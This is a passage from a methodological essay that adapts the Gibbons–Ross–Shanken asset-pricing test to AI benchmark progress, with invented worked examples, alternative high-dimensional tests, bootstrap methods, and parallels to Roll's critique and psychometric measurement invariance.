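The safest data set is a *fully observed block*, which has no missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked their count of factors in four such blocks, but these are small. One has 42 models but only four benchmarks, and the one with 13 benchmarks has too few models for the GRS test. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses a better block, with 45 models that answered every question on five benchmarks. That block comes from a public archive in which 59% of model pairs have no benchmark in common.

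Discarding incomplete data loses useful information. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, ranked the same models using either ten selected benchmarks or a much larger, sparser pool. The rankings from the larger pool predicted rankings on other benchmarks slightly better, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 instead of 0.80. For the GRS test, however, sparse data do more than reduce precision. Each benchmark's regression could use all the gains available for that benchmark, but then each entry of the residual covariance matrix would come from a different set of models. A matrix assembled this way can imply that some combination of benchmarks has a negative variance.

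A common evaluator makes larger blocks possible. Lin and Lin compared scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, with a collection of developer-reported scores. The Artificial Analysis data had 64% of its cells filled, compared with 10% for the developer-reported scores. A common evaluator also prevents differences in testing methods from looking like progress. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined a database of over 100,000 results and found that 98% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. If the new model's evaluator tended to give scores five points higher than the old model's evaluator, that difference would add 0.2 to the gain for scores near 50%, as much as the alpha in the earlier coding example.

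Developers' reports often mix sources in this way. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open models. In 22 of them, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports, and developers had rerun the rival models under one set-up in only eight.

Rerunning every model on every benchmark is expensive. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000 to run for nine models and nine benchmarks, or roughly $500 per model-benchmark pair. At that price, running 40 models on 15 agentic benchmarks would cost about $300,000. If the budget is limited, a smaller matrix with no missing scores is probably better than a large one with many gaps.

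The bootstrap of whole developer lines, which helps with overlapping gains, also suits related models. A fine-tuned model belongs in the same group as its base model, even if another company made it. When a developer has several lines that share data or methods, it is safer to draw whole developers, but this leaves few units to draw from. The 84 models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix come from only 13 developers, and 20 of the models are OpenAI's. With so few developers, the bootstrap tends to understate the uncertainty, so it is worth repeating the test with each developer left out in turn.

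## Running the test: a worked example, and what to do with many benchmarks

Once you have the gains and the composite, the GRS test takes only a few lines of code. Deciding how many benchmarks to test together and whether to trust the p-value is harder.

### From score matrix to p-value

1. Choose the developer lines, the benchmarks to test and a separate set of benchmarks for the composite, before looking at any intercepts.
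2. Convert every score to log-odds, correcting for guessing and faulty answer keys.
3. Subtract each model's log-odds score from its successor's. Keep the T gains that have scores on all N tested benchmarks and on those in the composite.
4. Average the gains on the composite's benchmarks, which gives one factor value for each gain. Calculate the factor's mean m and its variance V, dividing by T.
5. Regress each tested benchmark's gains on the composite. Collect the intercepts in a column **a** and the residuals in a table with T rows and N columns.
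6. For each pair of benchmarks, multiply their residuals row by row, add up the products and divide by T. These numbers form the matrix **S**.
7. Calculate F = ((T − N − K)/N) × a′S⁻¹a/(1 + m′V⁻¹m), and look up the p-value in the F distribution with N and T − N − K degrees of freedom.
8. Run the same procedure on simulated data and on a bootstrap, to see whether the p-value is reliable.

The documentation of FFdownload contains a short R function that carries out steps 5 to 7 and the factor calculations in step 4. Its example first deletes every month with a missing value. This loses little data with stock portfolios, but with benchmarks it could delete almost every row, so T is worth checking afterwards.

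### An example with five benchmarks

In this invented example, 15 developer lines have five models each, which gives T = 60 gains, four per line. There are N = 5 benchmarks to test and one composite built from other benchmarks. The composite's gains have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and each tested benchmark has a residual standard deviation of 0.5.

| Benchmark | Average gain | Loading | Predicted gain | Intercept | t-statistic |
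|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −1.41 |

Benchmark 3's average gain is twice the 0.20 predicted from its low loading, though it isn't the largest average gain. The standard error of each intercept is √(0.25 × 1.16/58), or 0.071.

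If the residuals of different benchmarks are uncorrelated, a′S⁻¹a is the sum of the squared intercepts divided by the residual variance, 0.0625/0.25 = 0.25. The multiplier is (60 − 5 − 1)/5 = 10.8, and the correction term is 1 + 0.4² = 1.16. The statistic is therefore

F = 10.8 × 0.25/1.16 = 2.33

The 5% cut-off with 5 and 54 degrees of freedom is about 2.39, so the test narrowly fails to reject. The p-value is 0.055.

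If the composite's standard deviation were 0.4, as in earlier examples, the correction term would be 2 and F only 1.35.

### One joint test or five single ones?

The test of benchmark 3's intercept alone has a p-value of 0.006. Multiplying by five for the Bonferroni correction gives 0.03, so the individual tests reject the hypothesis that all five intercepts are zero, but the joint test does not.

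When the residuals are uncorrelated, F is the average of the squared t-statistics, multiplied by 54/58. The squares are 2, 0.5, 8, 0 and 2. The 8 from benchmark 3 is much larger than chance usually produces, but the other four average 1.1, which is about what chance would give. Because the joint test spreads its power over all five benchmarks, those four dilute the evidence from benchmark 3.

The joint test does better than the Bonferroni correction when the evidence is spread across several benchmarks. If all five t-statistics were 1.8, none would reach the Bonferroni cut-off of 2.66, but F would be 3.0, with a p-value of about 0.02.

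Sentana separates the effects of adding another asset to a joint test. The asset may add evidence, which raises power. But the test must also allow for one more estimated alpha that could differ from zero by chance, and it has more parameters to estimate from the same data. The table shows how much these last two effects reduce power when only one benchmark has a nonzero true alpha, of 0.20. It uses the example's T, composite and residual variance, and assumes uncorrelated residuals.

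| Benchmarks tested | Chance that the GRS test rejects | Chance that Bonferroni picks out the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 81% |
| 5 | 53% | 59% |
| 40 | 11% | 32% |

With 40 benchmarks, the GRS test is hardly more likely to reject than it would be if every alpha were zero, because it has only 19 degrees of freedom left to estimate 780 correlations between residuals.

Running both tests and reporting whichever one rejects would raise the false alarm rate above 5%. A researcher who wants to use both should run each at 2.5%, and in this example neither would reject at that level.

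### Why correlated residuals change the answer

Now suppose every pair of residuals has a correlation of 0.5. The intercepts, standard errors and individual t-tests stay the same, but F nearly doubles.

This is because both the average of the five intercepts, 0.03, and the differences between them are evidence. The first two rows of the table show how much each contributes to a′S⁻¹a.

| | Uncorrelated residuals | Correlation of 0.5 |
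|---|---|---|
| From the average intercept | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| From differences between intercepts | 0.232 | 0.464 |
| a′S⁻¹a | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| F | 2.33 | 4.38 |
| p-value | 0.055 | 0.002 |
| Best attainable Sharpe ratio | 0.64 | 0.79 |

Shared luck can't explain differences between intercepts, as we saw with the two portfolios whose intercepts had opposite signs. With a correlation of 0.5, half of each residual's variance is shared, so only the other half can explain these differences. The same differences therefore add twice as much to the test statistic as they would if the residuals were uncorrelated. The average intercept adds less because the shared movement doesn't cancel out when we average the benchmarks.

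If the intercepts had all been equal, correlation between the residuals would have weakened the evidence. Five intercepts of 0.112 have the same sum of squares as those in the example, so they also give an F of 2.33 when the residuals are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, F falls to 0.78.

The Sharpe ratios show the same result. The composite alone has a ratio of 0.40. Adding the five benchmarks, optimally weighted, raises it to 0.64 if the residuals are uncorrelated and to 0.79 if they are correlated. Luck alone would typically raise it to about 0.52. With correlated residuals, benchmark 4 gets a small negative weight even though its intercept is zero, because subtracting it removes some of the movement it shares with the others.

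For the same reason, a benchmark with zero alpha can strengthen a joint test. On its own, benchmark 3 contributes 0.16 to a′S⁻¹a. Adding a zero-alpha benchmark whose residuals have a correlation of 0.5 with benchmark 3's raises the total to 0.21.

### More benchmarks than gains

The matrix that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected has 133 benchmarks and 84 models from 13 developers. Each developer has at least one line, and each line has one fewer gain than it has models, so there are at most 84 − 13 = 71 gains. The GRS test requires the number of gains, T, to exceed N + K, the number of benchmarks plus the number of factors. Testing all 133 benchmarks against one outside composite would therefore require more than 134 gains, so the statistic would be undefined even with no missing scores.

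Using half the benchmarks for the composite and testing the other 66 would barely help. The statistic could be computed, but its denominator would have only four degrees of freedom, and the 5% cut-off would be about 5.7.

**Grouping** is the traditional solution. Pesaran and Yamagata (2023) report in *Testing for Alpha in Linear Factor Pricing Models* that researchers typically apply the GRS test to 20 or 30 portfolios rather than to individual stocks. The equivalent for benchmarks is to average the gains within each group and test the averages.

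Grouping works well only if the benchmarks in each group have similar alphas. Averaging all five benchmarks in the example gives an intercept of 0.03 and a t-statistic of 0.95, which hides benchmark 3. Sentana concludes that random groups have little power beyond a test of the overall average. He recommends sorting by a characteristic likely to spread the alphas apart, such as company size, and expects industry groups to be too similar.

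A larger invented example shows how much the test result depends on how the benchmarks are grouped. In it, forty benchmarks have uncorrelated residuals, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ten have estimated intercepts of 0.10, and the other thirty have estimated intercepts of zero. T and the composite are the same as before.

| Benchmarks tested | F | 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 separately | 0.16 | 2.0 |
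| Four groups, with the ten spread evenly | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Four groups, with the ten together | 4.7 | 2.5 |

As with factors, the choice of groups must not depend on the intercepts.

**Regularisation** keeps the benchmarks separate and changes S so that it has an inverse. The usual method, ridge regularisation, adds a small constant to every variance on the diagonal. A combination of benchmarks that had no residual variance in the sample then has a little, so it can no longer make the statistic infinite.

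Adding a constant to each variance also biases the statistic. In the five-benchmark example with correlated residuals, adding 0.05 lowers a′S⁻¹a from 0.47 to 0.34, so the ordinary F table no longer applies. Chernov and colleagues correct for this bias using random matrix theory, which describes how large sample covariance matrices differ from the true ones. They find that their test, unlike the ordinary GRS test, gains power as the number of assets increases.

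*An adaptable generalization of Hotelling's T2 test* (2016) uses the same idea to compare the averages of two groups. It applies the idea to breast cancer data to find sets of genes whose DNA copy numbers differ between subtypes of the disease.

Massacci and colleagues point out that the regularised GRS test relies on assumptions similar to those of tests that average statistics over assets. These include independence over time, which overlapping gains violate.

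### Adding up the t-statistics

The sum-type test of Pesaran and Yamagata avoids inverting a covariance matrix. It adds up the squared t-statistics and compares the total with what chance would produce:

J = Σ(tᵢ² − v/(v − 2)) / √(N × Var(t²) × (1 + (N − 1)r̄²))

Here v is T − K − 1, v/(v − 2) is the average of a squared t-statistic when alpha is zero, and Var(t²) is its variance. The last term allows for correlated residuals, where r̄² is the average squared correlation between pairs of residuals. When N and T are large and the alphas are zero, J follows a standard normal distribution, and the test rejects when J exceeds 1.645.

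In the five-benchmark example, raising the residual correlations from 0 to 0.5 lowers J from 2.18 to 1.54, while the GRS statistic rises. Correlation only weakens the evidence in the sum-type test, but in the GRS test it also makes the differences between the intercepts harder to attribute to luck.

The example also shows that the large-sample normal approximation can be inaccurate with few benchmarks. Under that approximation, a J of 2.18 gives a p-value of 0.015, but the correct value for five independent benchmarks is about 0.04, because a sum of five squares is far from normally distributed. The error shrinks as benchmarks are added. In simulations, Pesaran and Yamagata found no major distortion with 60 months of data and as many as 5,000 stocks.

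Their result assumes that the residuals are only weakly correlated, so the number of stocks a missing factor affects must grow more slowly than the square root of N. The strongest missing factor in similar simulations in *High dimensional alpha test for linear factor pricing model with Lq-norm* (Zhao, Ma and Feng, 2026) affects 7 stocks out of 50 or 14 out of 200. But a missing coding capability could easily affect a third of all benchmarks.

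The correlations are also hard to estimate. Zhao and colleagues reduce noise by setting small estimated correlations to zero. With 133 benchmarks and 71 gains, their rule would discard every correlation below about 0.43. If each benchmark really had a correlation of 0.3 with 15 others, and the rule discarded all of these, the test statistic would be 53% too large. A test meant to reject a true model 5% of the time would then reject it about 14% of the time.

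### A few large alphas or many small ones

The maximum-type test, which is closely related to the Bonferroni correction, uses only the largest squared t-statistic, so it suits cases where one or two benchmarks have large alphas. For 133 benchmarks, the test's large-sample formula puts the cut-off at a t-statistic of 3.60. The Bonferroni cut-off, which allows for uncertainty in the residual variances, is 3.74 with 71 gains. If the t-statistics are independent, a cut-off of 3.60 would falsely reject about 7.5% of the time, so Bonferroni is the safer choice.

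Zhao and colleagues add up the fourth or sixth powers of the t-statistics, which gives tests between the sum and the maximum. A higher power gives more influence to the largest values, as the second column below shows for the five-benchmark example. The other columns come from their paper. The false rejections are from simulations with 60 periods and 50 to 200 stocks, where the target was 5%. The last column is the share of 60-month windows between 2005 and 2024 in which each test rejected the CAPM for the large American companies in the S&P 500 index.

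| Test | Share due to benchmark 3 | False rejections | CAPM rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 64% | 5.0–7.9% | 34% |
| Sum of fourth powers | 89% | 5.7–8.2% | 33% |
| Sum of sixth powers | 97% | 4.2–7.5% | 19% |
| Maximum | 100% | 5.0–10.1% | 13% |
| Combination of all four | – | 6.4–9.4% | 35% |

The sum-of-squares test rejected the CAPM more than twice as often as the maximum test did, which suggests that many stocks had moderate alphas rather than a few having huge ones. If the maximum test rejected more often for benchmarks, a few unusual benchmarks would be the likelier explanation.

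The combined test is useful when nobody knows which pattern to expect. It converts each test's p-value into tan(π(½ − p)), averages the results and converts the average back into a p-value. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.50 combine to 0.031. In simulations with 120 periods and 200 stocks, the combined test performed nearly as well as the best single test for most patterns. Among the single tests, the sum of fourth powers was a good compromise.

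Missing scores limit all these tests. Zhao and colleagues kept only companies with a return in every month of a window. A test that sums over benchmarks could instead use whatever gains each one has, with its own value of v, although the published theory doesn't cover this. Even then, with one factor, the variance of t² is finite only if the benchmark has at least seven gains, and the sixth-power test needs at least 15. If the scores in the 133-benchmark matrix were missing at random, a benchmark would have about four gains on average, which is too few even for tests that allow N to exceed T.

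### Adding noise on purpose

The randomised test of Massacci and colleagues needs no correlations between residuals at all. It even allows a strong missing factor, provided that the factor averages zero, and it tolerates some dependence over time. It works as follows:

1. Estimate each intercept with its own regression.
2. Rescale each estimate so that, as T grows, the result shrinks to zero if the true alpha is zero and grows without limit if it isn't.
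3. Add an independent draw from a standard normal distribution to each result.
4. Compare the largest total with the largest value that N such draws would normally produce.

When all the alphas are zero and T is large, almost only the artificial noise is left in step 3. The researcher generated that noise and knows its distribution exactly, so correlations in the data no longer matter.

The drawback is that the rescaling separates zero from non-zero alphas only when T is large. With the setting that Massacci and colleagues recommend for short samples, the rescaled value is √T × (a/s)², where s is the typical residual standard deviation. For benchmark 3, this is √60 × 0.4² = 1.24. With 133 benchmarks the cut-off is about 3.5, so benchmark 3 crosses it only if noise adds the remaining 2.26, which happens about 1% of the time. An intercept needs a t-statistic of about 4.8 for an even chance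 of crossing the cut-off, compared with 3.74 for Bonferroni.

Their simulations use 100 to 2,000 periods. At benchmark sizes, the test is a reasonable check for a very large alpha but would miss most moderate ones.

Two researchers with the same data can also get different p-values, because they draw different noise. Massacci and colleagues solve this by repeating step 3 many times and counting the rejections. For 133 benchmarks, their guideline gives 23 repetitions, and they recommend rejecting the factor model if at least 12 of them reject it.

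### Checking the test on simulated data

None of the published simulations resembles benchmark data, which has overlapping gains, uneven gaps and a noisy composite. A researcher can build one that does. It should simulate scores and calculate the gains from them, so that neighbouring gains share a model's error as they do in real data.

Each simulated model gets a general capability, and its score on each benchmark depends on that capability plus a residual. Part of the residual should carry over to the model's successor, and the rest should be new. Benchmarks in the same domain should have correlated residuals. The simulation then deletes the scores that are missing in the real data, sets every alpha to zero and runs all the steps, including building the composite.

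With 1,000 simulated data sets, an accurate 5% test should reject in about 36 to 64 of them. If it rejects in 84, the published cut-off is too low for these data, and a better cut-off is the value that only 5% of the simulated statistics exceed. The result depends on the assumed correlations, so it makes sense to try several, such as 0, 0.3 and 0.5 within a domain.

A second round of simulations measures each test's power to detect two patterns: an alpha of 0.20 on one benchmark, and an alpha of 0.05 on every benchmark. It is best to do this before testing the real gains, so that the results can guide the choice of test before anyone knows which one rejects.

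### A bootstrap by developer line

The bootstrap of whole developer lines works as follows:

1. Subtract each benchmark's estimated intercept from its gains, so that the null hypothesis holds in the data.
2. Draw 15 of the 15 lines at random, with replacement. Keep all the benchmark and composite gains of each chosen line together.
3. Run the regressions again and calculate F.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The p-value is the share of bootstrap statistics at least as large as the real one.

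Drawing with replacement repeats some lines and leaves others out. On average, a draw from 15 lines contains about ten different ones, which give about 39 different gains instead of 60. That is enough for five benchmarks. With 30 benchmarks, S would be close to singular in many draws, so the bootstrap statistics would be far too large and the test would miss real alphas.

Flipping the signs of the residuals avoids this problem. The researcher fits each regression without an intercept, then randomly picks 1 or −1 for each line and multiplies all of that line's residuals by it. Adding these residuals back to the predicted gains gives a new data set in which every alpha is zero. This method uses all 60 gains and preserves the correlations between benchmarks and within lines. It assumes that positive and negative residuals of the same size are equally likely.

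The bootstrap needs the same check on simulated data as the F-test. Massacci and colleagues cite evidence that two well-known bootstrap methods for testing alphas can reject far too rarely when returns are skewed and there are many assets.

If lines from the same company are related, all of a developer's lines should change sign together. With 13 developers there are 8,192 patterns of signs. Reversing every sign gives the same F, so only 4,096 patterns can give different values of F, which is still enough to calculate a p-value.

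## What a rejection or a non-rejection shows

If the GRS test rejects, and the simulations and bootstrap agree, at least one benchmark's average gain differs from what its loading predicts. The test can't identify the reason. The composite may leave out a real capability, developers may have trained models for a particular benchmark, or the data may be faulty.

### Causes of a nonzero alpha

Each cause produces its own pattern of alphas, and each has a check that helps to separate it from the others.

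| Cause | Pattern in the results | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing capability factor | Related benchmarks have alphas, and their residuals move together | Add a factor built from other benchmarks in that domain |
| Training aimed at one benchmark | One benchmark has an alpha but similar ones don't | Test the same skill in a different format |
| Leaked questions | The alpha appears only on questions that were available during training | Write new questions to the same recipe |
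| Wrong scale | The alpha belongs to a benchmark near its floor or ceiling | Repeat the test on another scale |
| Noisy composite | The alphas all have the same sign and are proportional to the loadings | Use more benchmarks in the composite, or an instrument |

A missing factor affects the alpha of every benchmark that depends on it. If coding skill improves by 0.25 per release more than general progress predicts, a benchmark with a loading of 0.8 on coding skill has an alpha of 0.20, and one with a loading of 0.4 has an alpha of 0.10. Adding a factor built from other coding benchmarks should remove both alphas.

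Leaked questions are harder to tell apart from training aimed at a benchmark, because both can raise a model's score on that benchmark alone. New questions of the same type separate the two, since practice helps a model answer them but memorised answers don't. Older models that saw neither the original questions nor the new ones should also answer both sets, to check that the new questions aren't harder.

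This check can reliably detect only a large effect. With 100 new questions and a score near 50%, the standard error in log-odds is 0.20, as large as a typical alpha for one release. An alpha of 0.20 per release adds up to 1.0 after five releases. If leaks caused all of it, a model that scores 73% on the old questions would score about 50% on the new ones.

In the earlier five-benchmark example, a noisy composite can't be the main cause. Noise would produce the largest alpha for benchmark 4, which has the highest loading. But benchmark 4 has an alpha of zero, and benchmark 3, which has the lowest loading, has the largest alpha.

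### When the test does not reject

A poor model can pass the test if the residuals are large. In the same example, doubling every residual standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers F from 2.33 to 0.58 and raises the p-value from 0.055 to about 0.7. The intercepts haven't changed, so the factor explains the average gains no better than before.

Researchers should therefore report the alphas with confidence intervals, whatever the p-value. For benchmark 3, the 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.34 with the original residuals and from −0.08 to 0.48 with the larger ones. The composite predicts a gain of 0.20 for this benchmark, so the wider interval includes no extra progress as well as a total gain more than three times the predicted one.

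An alpha estimate of zero may not show that the true alpha is negligible. Benchmark 4's estimate is zero, but its interval with the original residuals runs from −0.14 to 0.14. If we decide in advance that alphas smaller than 0.10 in either direction are too small to matter, this interval still includes alphas that matter. Narrowing it to ±0.10 would take nearly 120 gains, twice as many as the example has.

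### Roll's critique

Roll (1977), in *A Critique of the Asset Pricing Theory's Tests*, made a more basic objection to tests of the CAPM. The theory is about a market portfolio that contains every asset, including those nobody trades, but researchers test it with a stock index. Roll argued that the theory's only testable claim is that the true market portfolio is mean-variance efficient. The linear relation between beta and average return follows mathematically from that claim, so it isn't separate evidence.

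A CAPM test that uses a stock index in place of the true market portfolio tests only whether the index is efficient. The index can be efficient when the true portfolio is not, or the reverse, even if the two are highly correlated. Black, Jensen and Scholes had published evidence against the CAPM in 1972, but Roll showed that another portfolio fitted the theory perfectly in their data and had a correlation of 0.895 with their index. He acknowledged that this portfolio might not be a sensible proxy for the market, which must hold a positive amount of every asset.

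The same can happen with benchmarks. In the coding example, the composite had a Sharpe ratio of 1 and left coding with an alpha of 0.20. The best index, which gave 45% of its weight to coding, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.12 and left no alpha. The correlation between a composite and the best index is the ratio of their Sharpe ratios, here 1/1.12, or 0.89, so two researchers could choose composites this similar and reach opposite conclusions.

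A rejection shows that a particular composite doesn't account for the average gains, but another measure of general capability still could. Passing the test doesn't prove that the composite measures general capability, because in any sample some set of weights makes every alpha zero.

Shanken proposed a partial answer in 1987, which Prono (2009), in *Market Proxies, Correlation, and Relative Mean-Variance Efficiency*, describes and extends. If the true market portfolio is efficient and has a correlation of ρ with a proxy whose Sharpe ratio is θ, the true portfolio's Sharpe ratio is θ/ρ. No combination of assets can do better than that, so the true values must satisfy

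a′S⁻¹a ≤ θ²/ρ² − θ²

Larger alphas count against the theory itself and not just the proxy. In finance, the researcher has to assume a value for ρ.

We can estimate part of it with benchmarks. The correlation between two equally good composites gives their reliability, and ρ is the square root of that number. Suppose the reliability is 0.80. The composite in the five-benchmark example has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, so the limit is 0.16/0.80 − 0.16 = 0.04. Allowing for alphas of this size raises the p-value from 0.055 to about 0.16. In the version with correlated residuals, it rises from 0.002 to between 0.01 and 0.02, so noise in the composite is unlikely to explain that rejection.

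This estimate covers only the errors that two composites don't share. Roll's objection still applies in full if no existing benchmark measures, for example, the ability to run a project for several months, because every composite will then omit that ability and their high correlation won't reveal the omission.

Roll later defended the CAPM. In *A New Perspective on the Validity of the CAPM*, Levy and Roll (2012) looked for small changes to the estimated returns and risks that would make a market index efficient, and found that changes within the margin of error were enough. This is only weak support for the theory, since estimates this imprecise are compatible with many theories.

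### Test benchmarks that are too alike

The choice of test portfolios matters as much as the choice of proxy. Lewellen, Nagel and Shanken (2010), in *A skeptical appraisal of asset pricing tests*, warned that a model can have small pricing errors and a high R² across portfolios and still have little support. They mainly criticized testing models on portfolios sorted by size and book-to-market ratio. A few common factors drive most of the movement in these portfolios, so almost any new factor correlated with those factors will seem to explain average returns.

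Suppose, for example, that three benchmarks have loadings of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 on general progress and average gains of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose also that developers tend to write longer technical reports about models that improve more, and that report length is otherwise unrelated to the scores. Regressing the gains on the growth in report length might then give loadings of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45. The average gains are exactly 4/3 times these loadings, so report length appears to explain them perfectly.

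The GRS test would usually reject this factor, because the multiplier must be the factor's own average, not 4/3. If reports grew by 2 units per release on average, the predicted gains would be 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, all too high.

If one capability drives all the tested benchmarks, any accurate composite of gains will pass the Gibbons–Ross–Shanken test, so passing on 20 similar benchmarks is not much better evidence than passing on five.

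As one remedy, Lewellen and colleagues suggest adding portfolios with a different structure, such as industry portfolios. The test set for AI should likewise include benchmarks whose scores don't closely follow scores on the rest, such as visual pattern puzzles.

### Zero alphas and few factors are separate claims

The next table shows two invented sets of gains. In both, the composite gains 0.4 on average and every benchmark has a loading of 1. The table omits the independent noise found in real scores, although the GRS statistic would be undefined without it.

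| Release | Composite | Coding, set A | Mathematics, set A | Coding, set B | Mathematics, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In set A, both alphas are zero, but one factor doesn't explain all the variation. Some releases gain more in coding and others in mathematics, and this second factor accounts for 20% of the variance. It leaves no alpha because it averages zero. If ten domains each had some variation of their own, there could be about ten factors and still no alphas.

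Set B has the opposite result. One factor explains all the movement, and the correlation between the two benchmarks is 1. But coding has an alpha of 0.2 because it gains an extra 0.2 at every release, and this constant gain doesn't affect the correlation.

### Tests of the structure

To find out whether a few factors are enough, we need tests that examine how the benchmarks move together.

Residual correlations are the simplest check. With 60 gains, chance produces correlations of about 0.13 in either direction, so a correlation of 0.5 between the residuals of two coding benchmarks would point to a missing factor. When Kearns ran a similar check with model size as the only explanatory variable, the average rank correlation between 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of what the tasks share but leaves much unexplained.

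Confirmatory factor analysis compares the observed correlations with those implied by a proposed structure, such as one general factor plus one factor for each domain. It can reject a structure with too few factors even if that structure fits every average gain.

The results depend on the scale of the scores, as Kearns's exploratory factor models show. With raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that his five factors explained together. With log-odds scores and model size included, the largest factor's share was 41%. Kearns attributes the loss of the dominant factor to including size, but the change of scale is the more likely cause, because his log-odds model without size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14% for the three largest factors).

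**Predicting held-out benchmarks** tests whether the factors carry over to new tasks. Kearns estimated capabilities from 18 tasks and used the estimates to predict the best models' scores on the remaining one. His model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. Its advantage over principal components wasn't statistically significant, and one task accounted for about 70% of it.

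Predictions usually fit a separate average for each held-out benchmark, and when they do, they don't test alphas. A stricter test would estimate only the held-out benchmark's loading and predict its average gain as that loading times the composite's average gain. The error in this prediction would be the alpha.

Tests of the structure would detect the second factor in set A but miss the extra coding gain in set B, while the GRS test would do the reverse.

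### Scalar invariance

Psychologists have a close relative of the GRS test. They often want to know whether a difference in average scores between two groups reflects a difference in ability or a fault in the test. Their model of a test score is

score = τ + λ × ability + residual

where τ is the intercept and λ is the loading. If the loadings are the same in both groups, the difference in average scores is

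(difference in τ) + λ × (difference in average ability)

*Scalar invariance* means that the intercepts are also the same in both groups, so the groups' average scores must differ in proportion to the loadings. Suppose one group is 5 points higher in general ability. Tests with loadings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4 should then show differences of 5, 4 and 2 points. If the third test shows a difference of 4 points instead, its intercept differs by 2 points between the groups. If the groups are successive generations of AI models, this intercept difference is the benchmark's alpha.

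Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, show what goes wrong when researchers compare only the loadings. Of 110 invariance studies from 2005, only 27 tested the intercepts. In 69 of the studies, the researchers concluded that the test was invariant, but only 16 of those could rule out intercept differences. Earlier researchers had also found equal loadings in a Dutch intelligence test for children and concluded that it had little bias against ethnic minorities. Wicherts and Dolan reanalysed the test, including the intercepts, and concluded that the bias was severe.

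Whether an unequal intercept is a fault depends on what the test is meant to measure. Men in Spain and the Netherlands scored higher on a general knowledge subtest than their overall verbal ability predicted. Wicherts and Dolan treat this as bias if the aim is to measure verbal ability, but as a possible real difference if the aim is to measure general knowledge. Likewise, an alpha in coding can distort an index of general capability but still be real progress for someone who wants a programming assistant.

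The rise in IQ scores is the closest parallel to AI progress. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) used five intelligence tests to compare generations of test-takers, including Dutch adults tested between 1967 and 1999. Measurement invariance failed because some of the subtests, though not all, were biased. Like the later American study of children's IQ scores, this suggests that gains on different tests are seldom exactly proportional to the tests' factor loadings.

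Unlike this approach, the GRS test uses a series of gains instead of comparing two groups, lets the residuals have any pattern of correlations, and has an exact distribution in small samples when its assumptions hold. It also shows how much better a different weighting of the benchmarks could measure progress.

It has no separate term for measurement error in the factor, so noise in the composite can create false alphas. It also assumes that each benchmark's loading is the same across models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that factor studies of language models rarely check this assumption, although the models differ widely in design. Psychologists test whether loadings are equal across groups before they compare intercepts. We could do the same by estimating loadings separately for early and late releases, or for different developers.

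After a rejection, psychologists let the biased tests have different intercepts and estimate the change in ability from the other tests. This works only if enough unbiased tests remain. If developers trained for every benchmark and raised each score in proportion to its loading, neither method would detect it.

### One ability or many separate skills

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis of "Claudiness", calls the two possible explanations for the common factor the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, developers can only raise a single underlying ability. In the contingent world, each skill takes separate work, and developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things.

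Some AI systems have had one narrow skill, while others have had more general ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Data from either world can pass the GRS test. In the deep world, each benchmark's gain is its loading times the rise in the single ability, plus noise. For the contingent world, suppose no skill helps any other, and a developer always splits the E units of work in a release into 50% coding, 30% mathematics and 20% knowledge. If each unit of work on a skill raises its benchmark by 1, the gains are 0.5E, 0.3E and 0.2E, which are perfectly correlated. If a composite of other benchmarks gains 0.4E, the three loadings are 1.25, 0.75 and 0.5, and every alpha is zero.

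The contingent world would fail the test if the developer also did a fixed amount of coding work for every release, large or small, because coding would then have a positive alpha. The deep world can also fail, for example because of leaked questions, so a rejection doesn't show which world we are in either.

We need to see what happens when developers work on one skill and not another to tell the worlds apart. Burnham considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. He gives more weight to developers' spending on specialised training data, though they might buy such data even if training on one task helped with many others.

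He also suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that they can't have trained for. A strong correlation between scores on it and general capability would be evidence for the deep world. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Benchmarks on which the top models do badly may also get more attention, which would make weak generalisation look more common than it is.

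Later evidence from Epoch AI counts against a strict version of the contingent world, in which every skill needs training of its own. AI models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. They also do nearly as well at a large programming task in rare languages as in common ones. This evidence is less informative about work that is hard to check automatically, where Epoch AI considers it unclear how far models generalise.

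### Giving every model the same preparation

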